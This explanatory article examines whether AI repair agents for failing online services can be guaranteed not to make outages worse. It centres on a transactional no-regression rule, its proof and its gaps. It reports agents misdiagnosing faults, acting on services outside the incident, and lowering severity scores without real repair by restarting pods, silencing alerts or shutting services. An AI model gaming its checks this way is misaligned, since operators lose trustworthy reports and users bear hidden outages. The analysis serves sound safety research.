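# Can an automated repair agent be guaranteed never to make a failing system worse?

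## What automated repair is, and how a repair makes a failure worse

Automated repair, also called remediation, is the use of software to restore a running computer system that has begun to fail. Most of these systems are online services such as shops, payment processors and social networks. Engineers who take turns being on call have traditionally done the repairs. Their discipline is called site reliability engineering, or SRE. Scripts have long handled the most routine repairs. More recently, researchers and companies have started giving the job to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves and are usually built on a large language model. Any repair changes a system that is already failing, and a bad repair can turn a small fault into a large outage.

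### The systems and their alarms

Engineers usually build a sizeable online service out of microservices, small programs that each do one job (check a password, price a basket, store a post) and call one another over the network. This lets different teams release their parts separately, but it also means that a failure in one service can spread to others. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of automated operations, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault elsewhere look more abnormal than the service where the fault began.

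Many of these services run on Kubernetes, a platform that starts, stops and places programs across a pool of machines. An operator does not start the programs by hand. The operator writes a declaration (three copies of the payment service, this version, this network port), and small programs called controllers keep comparing the declaration with what is actually running and act to close any gap. The documentation page Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring the room toward the temperature on the dial. Engineers call the process reconciliation. If one of the three copies crashes, a controller starts another without anyone's help. (The Kubernetes term for a running copy is a pod.)

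Kubernetes already repairs things, but only by steering the system toward the declaration, and sometimes the declaration is wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the best-known no-regression rule, uses such a failure as its example. The declaration for a small social network gives the wrong port for the service that handles mentions of other users, so posts with mentions fail. Reconciliation cannot help, because the actual state already matches the declared state. A person or an agent has to edit the declaration, and Kubernetes will then enforce the edit even if it is wrong.

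Whether a service counts as failing depends on a target, called the service-level objective or SLO. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) uses two typical SLOs, which require that 99 percent of requests finish within 100 milliseconds and that fewer than 0.1 percent fail. An alert is an automatic warning that fires when a measurement stays past a limit for long enough. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts repair agents in charge of a live test system for about ninety minutes, has 44 alert rules. One fires when, for a full minute, a tenth of a service's requests have taken longer than a second. A symptom triggers an alert, but the cause may be anywhere in the system. When several faults were active at once, between 39 and 76 percent of the alerts in the benchmark's three test applications could have come from more than one fault.

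### One incident, from alert to rollback

Chen and colleagues split the response to a failure into four stages. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, localization is finding which component is at fault, diagnosis (or root-cause analysis) is finding out why, and mitigation is acting to stop the damage. In practice, the response is less orderly. For *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (2020), Chan and Cooper interviewed engineers who had responded to 20 incidents at Google, and they describe one response that went well.

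An on-call engineer gets a page that a front-end server is returning errors. While she looks at the dashboards, many more alerts fire. The error-rate charts show trouble in a few locations, and she suspects it will get much worse if she waits, so she has a teammate steer traffic away from those locations before she looks for the cause. She then checks the metrics, followed by the logs and request traces, and finds that a new line of code is crashing the jobs in the affected regions. She rolls the service back to its last stable version and checks that the errors have gone as the locations come back. Mitigation takes less than 20 minutes.

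Almost everything she did was reading charts, logs and traces, which left the system unchanged. Only the traffic change and the rollback altered it, and both were mitigation. STRATUS, the agent that Chen and colleagues built, divides its permissions the same way. The parts that detect and diagnose may run only read-only commands, while the parts that mitigate and undo may write. But *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, warns that diagnostic tests can have side effects. For instance, turning on detailed logging may make a slow service slower. A guarantee about repairs would have to cover such tests too.

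She also acted before she knew the cause, which is standard practice. The Google chapter tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause in a major outage, and borrows the flight-training rule that a pilot's first duty in an emergency is to fly the plane. This works because engineers can apply many mitigations without knowing the cause. Moving jobs off a faulty machine helps whichever part has broken, and reverting the latest change often helps before anyone knows what was wrong with it.

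Agents can also repair failures they have misdiagnosed. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 failures to diagnose and repair in a live test environment. Depending on the agent and the conditions, the repair succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. Some repairs succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis because the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual fix, and others because it kept trying. Each attempt makes another change to a live system, and STRATUS, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without distracting background events, averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

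A repair made without knowing the cause may also not last. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release keeps old objects in memory without limit. Memory fills, calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic pushes latency past the SLO. A restart may lower latency for a while, but it leaves the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but recovery is complete only when the downstream queues have returned to normal.

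### What a language model adds to a script

The simplest automated repairer is a table that matches alerts to actions. Tian and colleagues wrote one, called Runbook, to compare with their agents. An alert about errors or latency triggers a rollback, an alert about missing copies triggers a scale-up, and a failed pod or any unlisted alert triggers a restart. Runbook runs its action once per incident and marks the incident resolved if the action went through. It does not check whether the release it is about to roll back had anything to do with the slowdown.

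A language-model agent replaces the table with a loop of looking, planning and acting. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that much of what an operator needs to know is in tickets, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. A language model can read those alongside the metrics, call tools, and revise its plan as evidence comes in. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested averaged about 19 to 28 read-only queries before their first change.

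An agent can therefore take on failures, and make mistakes, for which nobody wrote a rule. Bilal and colleagues list incorrect diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe tool use, manipulated prompts and unrestrained execution among the new types of failure. Runbook may be crude, but anyone can read its nineteen rows and know everything it will do. This difference may partly explain why developers have been slow to give agents control. Of 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise a human, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change the system they monitor.

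### How a repair does harm

An agent that misdiagnoses a failure applies the repair for a different one. One experiment in *ARBITER* (2026), a study of guarded repair on Kubernetes, deploys a bad release that wastes processor time. A controller that detects only the high load may add more copies of the bad release when it should roll the release back. Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to fixate on the first anomaly they find. In one of their test scenarios, a database has the wrong password set, and the service that depends on it keeps crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, although they had also found that the network connection to the database worked and the application's own connection did not.

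A repair by a person or a program can also change the wrong component. In another Google incident that Chan and Cooper describe, availability had fallen from 99.9 to 91 percent, and an engineer responsible for a back-end service tried to give it more quota. He misunderstood the configuration tool, and his change instead removed a back-end server in one location, which raised error rates in the others. Because he considered the change safe, he pushed it everywhere at once and did not watch it closely, and his colleague had to search the logs of several back ends to connect the new errors to it. Tian and colleagues tested ReAct, a simple agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The share of the agent's actions that fell outside the set of services the incident could affect was 22 percent with one language model and 35 percent with another.

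Restarting even the right service can be dangerous, because other services depend on it. A restart cuts off the requests the service was handling. Its callers wait, time out and try again, and then their own callers do the same. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one click can become 27 requests at the bottom layer, and in bad cases the overload sustains itself after the restart is over. Bindschaedler used call records from the production systems of the Chinese company Alibaba to estimate a restart's blast radius, the number of services it affects. The median was 8, the 99th percentile 59 and the maximum 177. The service with the most callers had 74.

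Those figures come from recorded calls rather than actual restarts, so they estimate how many services a disturbance could reach, not how many would fail. They may also be too low, because incomplete records hide dependencies. When half the traces are sampled, only 46 percent of the links between services show up. Partial releases and shifts in traffic also change which services call which while the system runs, so a list of safe restarts drawn up in advance goes out of date.

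A service can be restarted and a mistaken setting can be changed back, but a deleted file with no copy is lost for good. STRATUS therefore rejects destructive commands or converts them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A repair can also destroy data by getting a service running again. According to the Google chapter, if a bug is corrupting records, freezing the system may be better than letting it continue. An agent that detected only the frozen service and restarted it would allow the corruption to resume.

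Tian and colleagues measured the overall effect on users. They subjected each repairer to about sixty faults in an hour, counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and divided that count by the count from a run with the same faults and no repairer. A result above 100 percent means users were worse off with the repairer than without it. Seven of the 19 configurations exceeded 100 percent, ranging from 100.8 to 150.5 percent, with Runbook at 111.

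Some of this is chance. The agent ORBIT changed nothing in any of its runs and still scored 92.8 percent with one model and 98.6 with another, so a gap of seven points can arise without any repairs. Another agent, OpsMem, scored 124 percent after five actions in three runs, so either those actions did a lot of damage or the noise is even larger. The worst performer executed 68 actions and aimed nearly half of them at services with no live fault, but another agent with almost identical counts scored 92. The schedule was also deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at a time. The results make it plausible that repair agents often leave users worse off than doing nothing would, but they are too noisy to rank the agents by harm.

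### Safety and liveness

ORBIT made no repairs, so it was safe in the sense that none of its repairs could do harm, but it also fixed none of the faults. Computer scientists would say it had a safety property but lacked a liveness property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. For a repair agent, the safety property is that no repair leaves the system worse than the agent found it, and the liveness property is that the system eventually recovers.

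Chen and colleagues class their rule, Transactional No-Regression, as a safety property. They argue that it also makes recovery more attainable, because an agent whose failed attempts do no lasting damage can safely make more of them. A guarantee that an agent meets by doing nothing is easy to give but of little use. A useful guarantee would let the agent change services that dozens of others may depend on, often before it knows the cause of the failure. Can anyone guarantee that such an agent will never leave a system worse than it found it, and what would have to be true of the agent, the system and the measure of "worse" for that guarantee to hold?

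## The no-regression rule and its proof

Transactional No-Regression, or TNR, borrows its main idea from databases. A bank transfer takes money out of one account and puts it into another, and a database handles the two changes as one transaction, keeping both or canceling both. Chen and colleagues treat a repair the same way. The agent runs a short series of commands and then measures how bad the system's state is. If the state is worse than before, the agent undoes all the changes; otherwise, they stay.

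### States, commands and assumptions

In the paper's model, the live system is in one of a set of states, each with a severity µ. Severity is a whole number that counts alerts, broken service agreements and lost machines, with a weight for each. A severity above zero means that something is wrong. In one further state, the crash state, the system is completely unavailable. Its severity is infinite, so every other state counts as better.

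STRATUS has four agents, for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo, and only the last two may issue write commands. In the model, only these commands change the system's state. Real systems also change when traffic grows, a fault spreads or a Kubernetes controller acts, but the model does not include these changes.

TNR rests on three assumptions. Writer exclusivity means only one agent with write access runs at a time, holding a lock that keeps other writers out. Faithful undo means that, after an abort, undo restores the checkpointed state exactly. The bounded risk window limits a transaction to K commands (20 in STRATUS). Chen and colleagues state that their implementation enforces all three, but concede that perfect undo of every conceivable change "remains a practical challenge".

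### Checkpoint, execute, commit or abort

A transaction begins when the mitigation agent, holding the lock, records the current state as a checkpoint. The agent then runs its commands in order. After the last one, it compares the severity of the end state with that of the checkpoint:

*Commit if µ(end) ≤ µ(start). Otherwise abort.*

The changes stay after a commit, and the undo agent restores the checkpoint after an abort. A crash at any point forces an abort. Under the rule, a transaction that crashes the system ends in the crash state, even if its later commands would have recovered it.

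Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with four repairs and made-up severities.

| Repair | Commands | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a machine | Close it to new work, move its programs elsewhere, adjust the number of copies | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | Stop all copies, install the new version, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
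| Upgrade to a faulty version | Stop all copies, install the faulty version, start three copies | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |
| One-command fix | Apply the fix | 15 → x | Commit if x is at most 15 | At most 15 |

Emptying a machine temporarily raises severity from 12 to 18, because programs cannot serve requests while they are moving. Severity ends at 9, so the agent commits. The faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 30, so the agent aborts and the undo agent brings severity back to 15. A rule that allowed no rise at any step would have stopped the faulty upgrade sooner, but it would also have stopped the two repairs that worked.

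### The proof

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first observes the failure. Chen and colleagues call a state externally visible if it occurs outside any transaction. The visible states are therefore the first observed state, the state after any read by the detection or diagnosis agent, and the state after each commit or abort. Their lemma is that every visible state has severity at most b.

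The proof is by induction. The severity of the first visible state is b by definition, so that state is within the limit. The inductive step assumes that a given visible state is within the limit and considers the next visible state, which can arise in only three ways.

- An agent reads. Reading changes nothing, so the severity stays the same.
- A transaction commits. The lock has kept other agents from changing anything in the meantime, and the commit test has confirmed that the end severity is no higher than the start severity, which was at most b.
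- A transaction aborts. Faithful undo brings back the exact state in which the transaction began, and its severity was at most b.

In each case the next visible state is also within the limit, and so is every later one during the incident. Suppose an incident begins at severity 15, the good upgrade lowers it to 11, and a later attempt raises it as high as 30 before the agent aborts that attempt. The visible severities are 15, 11 and 11.

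The argument uses the lock and faithful undo. It doesn't depend on the value of K, so it would work as well with K = 20,000 as with K = 20. Chen and colleagues define undo only for ordinary states, but their abort rule also requires it after a crash. The lemma therefore holds only if undo can restore a system that is completely unavailable.

Few agent systems come with a proof. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) graded the public evidence on 50 agent systems, 12 of them research prototypes. The prototypes had 56 stated guarantees about recovery, and 12 of those guarantees had a formal definition or proof. Hapuarachchi found no public report of any of the 56 at work in real operation.

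### Why TNR is a safety property

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. This gives safety an exact definition. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

*If σ is not in P, then σ has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P.*

TNR fits this definition. Its property is the set of runs in which no visible state has a severity above b. If the visible severities are 15, 11, 17, the third state breaks the property, and it stays broken even if the system later recovers fully. The proof also follows the method Alpern and Schneider describe for safety properties, which is to find an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "severity is at most b".

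The commit rule guarantees slightly more than the lemma, because it never lets visible severity rise from one transaction to the next. The lemma alone would allow visible severities of 15, then 9, then 14, since none of them is above 15. Under the rule, an attempt that starts at 9 and ends at 14 aborts, because the rule compares each transaction with its own starting point.

Severity can stay level, however. Chen and colleagues write that it "decreases monotonically", but their test only requires it to be "no higher than" before, so a transaction that achieves nothing passes. An agent could restart the same healthy service repeatedly, commit every time, and comply fully with TNR while the original fault remained.

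TNR is a safety property, so it does not guarantee recovery. Recovery is a liveness property, and proving it would require showing that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Severity could be that quantity. It is a whole number, so from 15 it can drop at most 15 times before reaching zero. But the proof would also have to assume that, from any unhealthy state, the agent eventually finds a transaction that lowers severity. Nobody can guarantee that for a language model, and STRATUS at its best left four of 13 repair problems unsolved in one benchmark. Requiring each transaction to strictly lower severity would rule out the all-night restarts, but the agent could still fail on every attempt. The stricter test would also block any repair that needs a neutral step first, such as adding spare capacity before moving work.

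In its experiments, STRATUS appears to have used a stricter test than the published rule. After each attempt, it checks whether the alert has cleared, whether user requests succeed and whether all components are healthy. If any check fails, it undoes the attempt and starts again from the original faulty state. A drop in severity from 15 to 11 that left some alerts firing would satisfy the published rule but fail this test. Visible severity still never rises, provided full recovery counts as no worse than the starting state, but the agent also undoes partial improvements.

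### A system that stands still

The proof assumes that a read leaves the system unchanged. The read command itself changes nothing, but the system can change while an agent reads. In the earlier example, the payment service's new release slowly fills its memory. If the diagnosis agent spends ten minutes reading the logs, severity may rise from 15 to 20 without a single write. The severity of a visible state is then above b, even though every agent has followed every rule. The lemma holds in the model, where only agents change the system. For a real system, it shows at most that the agent's own committed changes did not raise the measured severity.

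The system can also improve by itself, as it did in a run that Chen and colleagues publish in full. A test application for hotel bookings had lost the storage definitions its databases needed. On its second attempt, STRATUS created all six missing definitions, which was the correct repair. When the agent last looked, 9 of the application's 19 pods were still not running. Kubernetes kept restarting them, and after a 300-second wait the application passed its checks.

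If the agent had measured severity right after the last command, it would have missed most of that recovery and might have undone a correct repair. The commit rule compares two states but does not specify when to measure the second. Waiting longer allows a more accurate measurement of a good repair but leaves a bad one in place for longer.

### The hidden path

Chen and colleagues call the severities that the system passes through during a transaction the hidden µ-path. In the faulty upgrade, the hidden path is 15, 24, 30, while the visible record is 15, 15. They write that an aborted transaction leaves "no trace" on the visible states.

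The path is hidden only from the other agents, which do not act on the system's state until the transaction ends. A customer who tries to pay while severity is at 30 experiences the full failure. If the transaction then aborts, the customer's outage is not covered by the lemma.

In work on databases, "visible" usually has a stronger meaning. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adapts database guarantees to AI agents. Under its definition, a transaction's effects become visible only if every required step succeeds. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use outside tools, achieves this by staging, or holding back outside effects until the commit. For example, if an agent prepares a message to a customer, the system sends it only after all checks have passed, so the customer never receives it if the transaction aborts.

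A live repair doesn't have that option, because stopping a service is itself the outside effect. Bindschaedler, whose repair system also groups actions into transactions, notes that each action takes effect immediately and that even a reversible action can cause harm before it is reversed.

One can put a number on the harm by multiplying severity by time. Suppose a system sits at severity 15 for ten minutes while nobody touches it. That makes 150 severity-minutes. Now suppose that an agent tries the faulty upgrade during those ten minutes, with these invented durations:

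| Phase | Minutes | Severity | Severity-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the upgrade | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| With the faulty version running | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| After undo | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 10 | | 237 |

The attempt added 87 severity-minutes, an increase of 58 percent, even though TNR held throughout. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, and nine failures like this one would add 783 severity-minutes while the visible severity stayed at 15.

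Even a successful transaction makes the system temporarily worse. While the agent empties the machine, severity rises from 12 to 18, adding six severity-minutes for every minute the work takes. Severity then falls to 9, saving three severity-minutes per minute compared with leaving the system at 12. The repair therefore needs two minutes of improved service to make up for each minute of disruption. It is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise have lasted all day, but not if the fault was about to clear by itself.

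The lemma holds even in the extreme case, the crash state, where a transaction takes the whole service down for an hour before undo restores the checkpoint. It also holds if the undo never finishes, because no further visible state occurs and so none can exceed b. Alpern and Schneider represent a run that has stopped by repeating its last state forever. Under this convention, the visible record of a system stuck at 30 repeats 15 forever.

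### What K limits

Strictly, the bound K limits only the number of commands in a transaction, although Chen and colleagues present it as a limit on the transaction's complexity and on how long the agent holds the lock. One command can stop every copy of a service, so even with K = 1, severity can go from 15 to infinity before undo brings it back.

The number of commands also doesn't determine how long a transaction lasts. In the hotel-booking run, the agent created the six storage definitions within about 30 seconds, but they took ten times as long to take effect. Some commands never finish, such as one that opens an interactive terminal session and waits for typing that an agent cannot supply. Chen and colleagues report that 10.5 percent of the commands STRATUS issued with the language model GPT-4o would have caused a hang if its filters had not blocked them. A time limit on each command,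 combined with K, would limit how long the commands take in total, but not how long the undo takes.

Chen and colleagues chose the value of 20 because the success rates of all the agents they tested levelled off after 15 steps. They ran several agents on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of failures in test cloud applications, and varied the total number of steps each agent could take on a problem from 3 to 30. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the problems in three steps and about 54 percent in ten.

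The experiment shows that 20 steps are usually enough for an agent to finish its work, but it did not measure harm, so it is not evidence that a limit of 20 commands is safe. In most of the benchmark's problems, the agent only has to detect or diagnose a failure, which changes nothing in the system. The limit also applied to the whole task, whereas K applies to one transaction.

### Rules that would cover the path

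The simplest addition to TNR would be a cap on peak severity. The agent would measure severity after every command and abort as soon as it passed a fixed level. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a practical version in a design for repairing large networks, which starts an automatic rollback when health measurements degrade beyond set thresholds.

A peak cap shortens harm but doesn't prevent it, because users have already felt the excess severity by the time a measurement shows it. The level of the cap is also hard to choose. In the paper's examples, a cap of 20 would stop the faulty upgrade at 24, but it would also stop the good one at 22. Both upgrades begin by stopping every copy of the service, and at that point nobody can tell them apart by severity.

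Duration helps separate harmful actions from brief, ordinary disruptions. To score experiments, Bindschaedler counts an action as harmful if, for more than 30 seconds, it makes latency or the error rate more than ten percent worse than the average over the minute before the agent's first action. The first five seconds after an action do not count, to allow for an ordinary restart. If severity meant latency, this definition would count the faulty upgrade as harmful even though undo later reversed it. But it would not count a complete outage of 25 seconds, so it also needs a limit on peak severity.

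Another option is to cap total severity over time. Researchers have studied a similar rule in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that a learner's performance never fall significantly below that of a known baseline policy. The paper calls it impossible for the learner never to do worse than the baseline, so it allows a limited total shortfall. Before trying something new, the learner estimates whether a poor result would exceed that limit, and if so, it follows the baseline.

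The usual way to build such a budget suits slow learning better than an outage. Suppose the baseline is to leave the system alone, and the agent may cause at most ten percent more severity-minutes than that. At severity 15, each minute of waiting adds 1.5 severity-minutes to the budget. The agent would have to leave the system failing for 51 minutes before the budget allowed the faulty upgrade. An operator would do better to grant a fixed allowance at the start of the incident.

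A limit on the running total can also allow one very harmful repair if earlier repairs went well. An agent that had saved thousands of severity-minutes could cause that many in a single attempt and still be within the limit. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) addresses this problem by applying the limit to every episode separately. The equivalent for repairs is a separate limit for each transaction.

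Checking a running total only at intervals weakens the guarantee less than one might expect, because the total still includes whatever happened between checks. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) considers a relaxed rule under which the learner must satisfy its limit only at certain checkpoints. TNR also checks only at intervals, at the end of each transaction, but it checks the severity at that moment, so the check doesn't count what happened in between.

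Caps on peak or total severity are also safety properties, because a run that exceeds the cap does so at an identifiable moment and nothing later can reverse it. So TNR being a safety property is no reason to leave out the hidden path. Enforcing a cap is hard in practice because the agent must measure severity continuously, stop early enough that the harm done during the undo also fits under the cap, and give the crash state a finite severity, since even one second at infinite severity would exceed any cap. If the cap were 50 extra severity-minutes per transaction and the undo were instant, the agent would abandon the faulty upgrade after about four and a half minutes. The good upgrade, at seven points above its starting severity, would have about seven minutes to finish.

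## Measuring "worse": severity scores and the choice of baseline

The proof of Transactional No-Regression does not depend on what the severity score µ measures. If µ were 15 in every state short of a total crash, an agent could break one service after another, commit every time and still satisfy the lemma. How useful the guarantee is to users therefore depends on what µ counts and on the baseline the agent compares it with.

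### What STRATUS counts

Chen and colleagues define severity as a weighted sum:

*µ = w₁ × (alerts firing) + w₂ × (service-level agreements broken) + w₃ × (machines lost)*

A service-level agreement is a promise to customers about performance. The paper requires the three weights to be positive but gives no values for them.

The proof is about this sum, but it is unclear whether STRATUS ever calculates it. Chen and colleagues mention a "continuous severity metric", but the implementation they describe relies on the three pass/fail checks of alerts, user requests and component health. The log of their hotel-booking run records each validation as a success or a failure, with a list of issues such as a crashing container, but no severity value.

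One STRATUS test case shows why the checklist needs more than one item. A service had started with the wrong program file, but its container ran and Kubernetes reported every pod as healthy. When STRATUS sent test traffic, 115 of 117 requests failed. The agent then found the wrong file and corrected it, and in the next test all 120 requests succeeded. If it had checked only the pods, it would have declared the service repaired while 98 percent of requests were failing.

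The weighted sum might have done little better. No machine was lost, so the score would have depended on the alerts and agreements the operator had set up. Suppose the only agreement covered the error rate. Breaking it adds one violation whether 2 percent of requests fail or 98 percent, because the formula counts violations regardless of size. A repair that raised the failure rate from 2 to 98 percent would pass the commit test unless it also set off a new alert.

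Clark and colleagues describe a similar failure in an online shop. The front end had lost the address of the shopping-cart service, so cart requests failed while all pods kept running. STRATUS scanned the pods, found no crash, and changed an unrelated service with a suspiciously low memory limit, which the benchmark had planted as a distraction, so the cart stayed broken. OpenAI's coding agent Codex started from the request traces, found the failing cart calls and restored the address.

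### Trade-offs inside one number

A single score lets an improvement in one place pay for damage in another. Take weights of 1 for an alert, 5 for a violation and 3 for a lost machine:

| | Alerts | Violations | Lost machines | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| After the repair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

The agent commits, although the system has lost another machine. With a weight of 5 for a machine, severity would have risen from 16 to 17 and the agent would have aborted. So the decision depends on whether a machine counts for more than four alerts, a judgment the operator may never have made consciously. The score would also be the same if the agent had merely silenced the four alerts.

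A stricter rule would require that none of the three counts rise. It needs no weights, and it allows exactly the repairs that pass under every choice of positive weights. It would block the repair in the table.

The rule would also block good repairs. Suppose the agent takes a faulty machine out of service, and all six alerts and the violation clear. Severity falls from 14 to 6, but the number of lost machines rises from one to two, so the agent has to undo the repair. Yet silencing all six alerts and changing nothing else would pass. So would repairing the payment service while breaking the search service, because the number of violations stays at one. To catch that swap, the agent would have to compare lists instead of counts and reject any repair that adds a new item. An operator might do best to set fixed limits on the few things that should never be traded for improvements elsewhere,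 and use a weighted sum for the rest.

### Lowering the score without repairing the system

An agent can lower a score in the wrong way without intending to cheat. In the ITBench benchmark, success depends mainly on whether alerts have stopped. STRATUS succeeded in eight of the 18 repair problems by restarting the failing pods one by one. The faults disappeared because the tool that injected them could not recognise the new pods. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not fix lasting faults in real systems, such as wrong settings or defective hardware.

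Operators can deny the agent permission to edit alert rules, but the agent can still lower the severity score indirectly. If it shuts down a failing service, that service stops returning errors. If it rejects customers' requests before they reach the system, the error rate measured inside the system falls. Test requests sent from outside are harder to manipulate because they check whether a customer's request would succeed, but they cover only the functions that somebody thought to test.

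### Harm that appears later

Some repairs cause damage after the agent has measured the result. In one failure that Clark and colleagues built, they change a hotel-booking application's settings so that connections time out after 50 milliseconds and each failed call gets up to 30 retries. They then raise the load to 3,000 requests per second and briefly overload the processors. The retries keep the overload going after the original disturbance has ended, which engineers call a metastable failure.

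An agent could make the same settings change to fix slow connections. If it did so on a quiet evening, no alert would fire and the agent would commit the change. A brief disturbance on a busy morning would then be enough to make the application collapse.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects may go unnoticed if they trigger no immediate alert, and add that without TNR there is no guarantee that anyone will find and reverse them. TNR doesn't guarantee this either, because its commit test uses the same alerts. When an unnoticed side effect later causes a collapse, the agent treats it as a new incident and takes the new, higher severity as its baseline. The rule limits severity only within one incident, so an agent could follow it every time while the system got worse from month to month.

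### Noisy measurements

Even a well-chosen score varies by chance. In the hotel-booking run, all 117 test requests failed in the checks during the agent's first attempt, but only 63 of 117 failed in the last check before the undo. The attempt is unlikely to have caused the improvement, because the only change the undo agent found to reverse was a storage definition with a setting the databases could not use. More likely, some services happened to be running between crashes when the test traffic arrived.

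The opposite happened after the correct repair. When the agent last checked, 9 pods were down, the same number as at its first check. Three of the six databases had started by then, but several services that had been up at the first check were down. A commit test based on the number of failed pods would have shown no progress.

A sample of 117 requests is enough to detect a service that fails 98 percent of the time, but it is too small to check the 0.1 percent error limit that Bindschaedler uses. If a repair left one request in a hundred failing, ten times that limit, all 117 requests would still succeed about 31 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, the agent would need about 3,000 requests without a failure, which would take more than four minutes at the pace of the STRATUS test.

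Noise also tends to make repairs look better than they are. A measurement is most likely to cross the alert limit and start an incident at an unusually bad moment, so the next reading will often be lower even if the agent does nothing.

Even a small error rate can make a harmful repair likely over many transactions. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's transactions are harmful but pass the commit test by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten transactions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. After 35 transactions it is more than half. To keep the chance at 1 percent over a hundred transactions, the operator would need an error rate of about 0.01 percent per transaction. Some mistakes aren't independent. If no alert covers a certain service, the agent will accept the same harmful repair every time.

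### Two other definitions of harm

Researchers who test repair agents have had to define harm for themselves, and their definitions differ. Bindschaedler's definition, given earlier, is a rise in latency or errors to more than ten percent above their level in the minute before the agent first acted, lasting more than 30 seconds.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure collateral damage, the percentage of previously unaffected services that are degraded after a repair. Their system, GuardedAct, tries each repair in a simulated copy of the application before running it. In the simulator, a service is degraded if its 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99 percent of requests finish) rises by more than 50 percent, or its error rate by more than five percentage points. They do not say whether they used the same limits to measure collateral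 damage in their experiments.

The definitions lead to different verdicts on the same event. The table shows each definition applied to one service's figures, using the simulator's limits for GuardedAct.

| What happens to the service | Bindschaedler | Cai and colleagues | STRATUS severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was healthy; latency rises 40 percent and stays there | Harm | No damage | Rises only if latency crosses a set limit |
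| It was healthy; errors rise from 0.05 to 0.5 percent and stay there | Harm | No damage | Rises only if errors cross a set limit |
| It was already failing; errors rise from 20 to 60 percent and stay there | Harm | Not collateral damage | Unchanged if the violation already counted |
| It was healthy; it goes down for 20 seconds and recovers | No harm | Degraded for a third of the 60-second simulation | Unchanged at the end |

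The two definitions also use different units, so readers can't compare the two papers' harm percentages directly. If every repair badly degraded one of 25 healthy services, the harm rate would be 100 percent by the first definition and 4 percent by the second.

Each definition also has gaps. Cai and colleagues consider a service healthy if its latency is within 20 percent of the level before the incident and its error rate stays below 1 percent for three checks in a row. A service whose latency has risen by 30 percent is therefore neither healthy nor degraded.

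Bindschaedler's limit is relative, so it stops working when nearly all requests are already failing. With 98 percent of requests failing, as in the wrong-file case, a ten percent increase would bring the error rate to an impossible 108 percent, so no action could count as harmful by its error rate. The limit can also make a harmless action look harmful, because the minute used for comparison may include time before the fault. Suppose a fault makes 30 percent of requests fail and the agent acts 20 seconds later. The average error rate over the previous minute is 10 percent, so an action that changes nothing would look harmful because errors continue at 30 percent.

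### Worse than what?

TNR compares severity at the end of a transaction with severity at the beginning, which is the right comparison only if the system would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose severity is 15 and would rise to 20 if nobody acted, but a repair holds it to 17. Because 17 is more than 15, the agent undoes a useful repair, and severity can then rise to 20. Now suppose severity would have fallen from 15 to 8 without help, but a poor repair lowers it only to 12. The agent keeps this repair because 12 is less than 15, and users are worse off than if it had done nothing.

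The second case does occur. Bindschaedler compared an agent with Kubernetes' automatic restarts. For services that receive no direct outside traffic, the automatic restart took about 10 seconds and the agent about 23. The language model alone took 13 seconds to diagnose the fault, plan the repair and check it. The agent's repairs were successful compared with the failed state, but they made the outage more than twice as long as the automatic restart did.

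Researchers ran into this problem years earlier, when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects, meaning damage unrelated to the task. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post by miclchen, traces the work to test environments that Leike and colleagues published at DeepMind in 2017. In one of them, a puzzle, an agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a longer route and push it aside. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) later designed penalties for irreversible actions. They noticed that a simple penalty reaches its maximum after the first such action, which leaves the agent no reason to be careful afterwards. The STRATUS score has a similar flaw, since a violation that already counts can get worse without changing the score.

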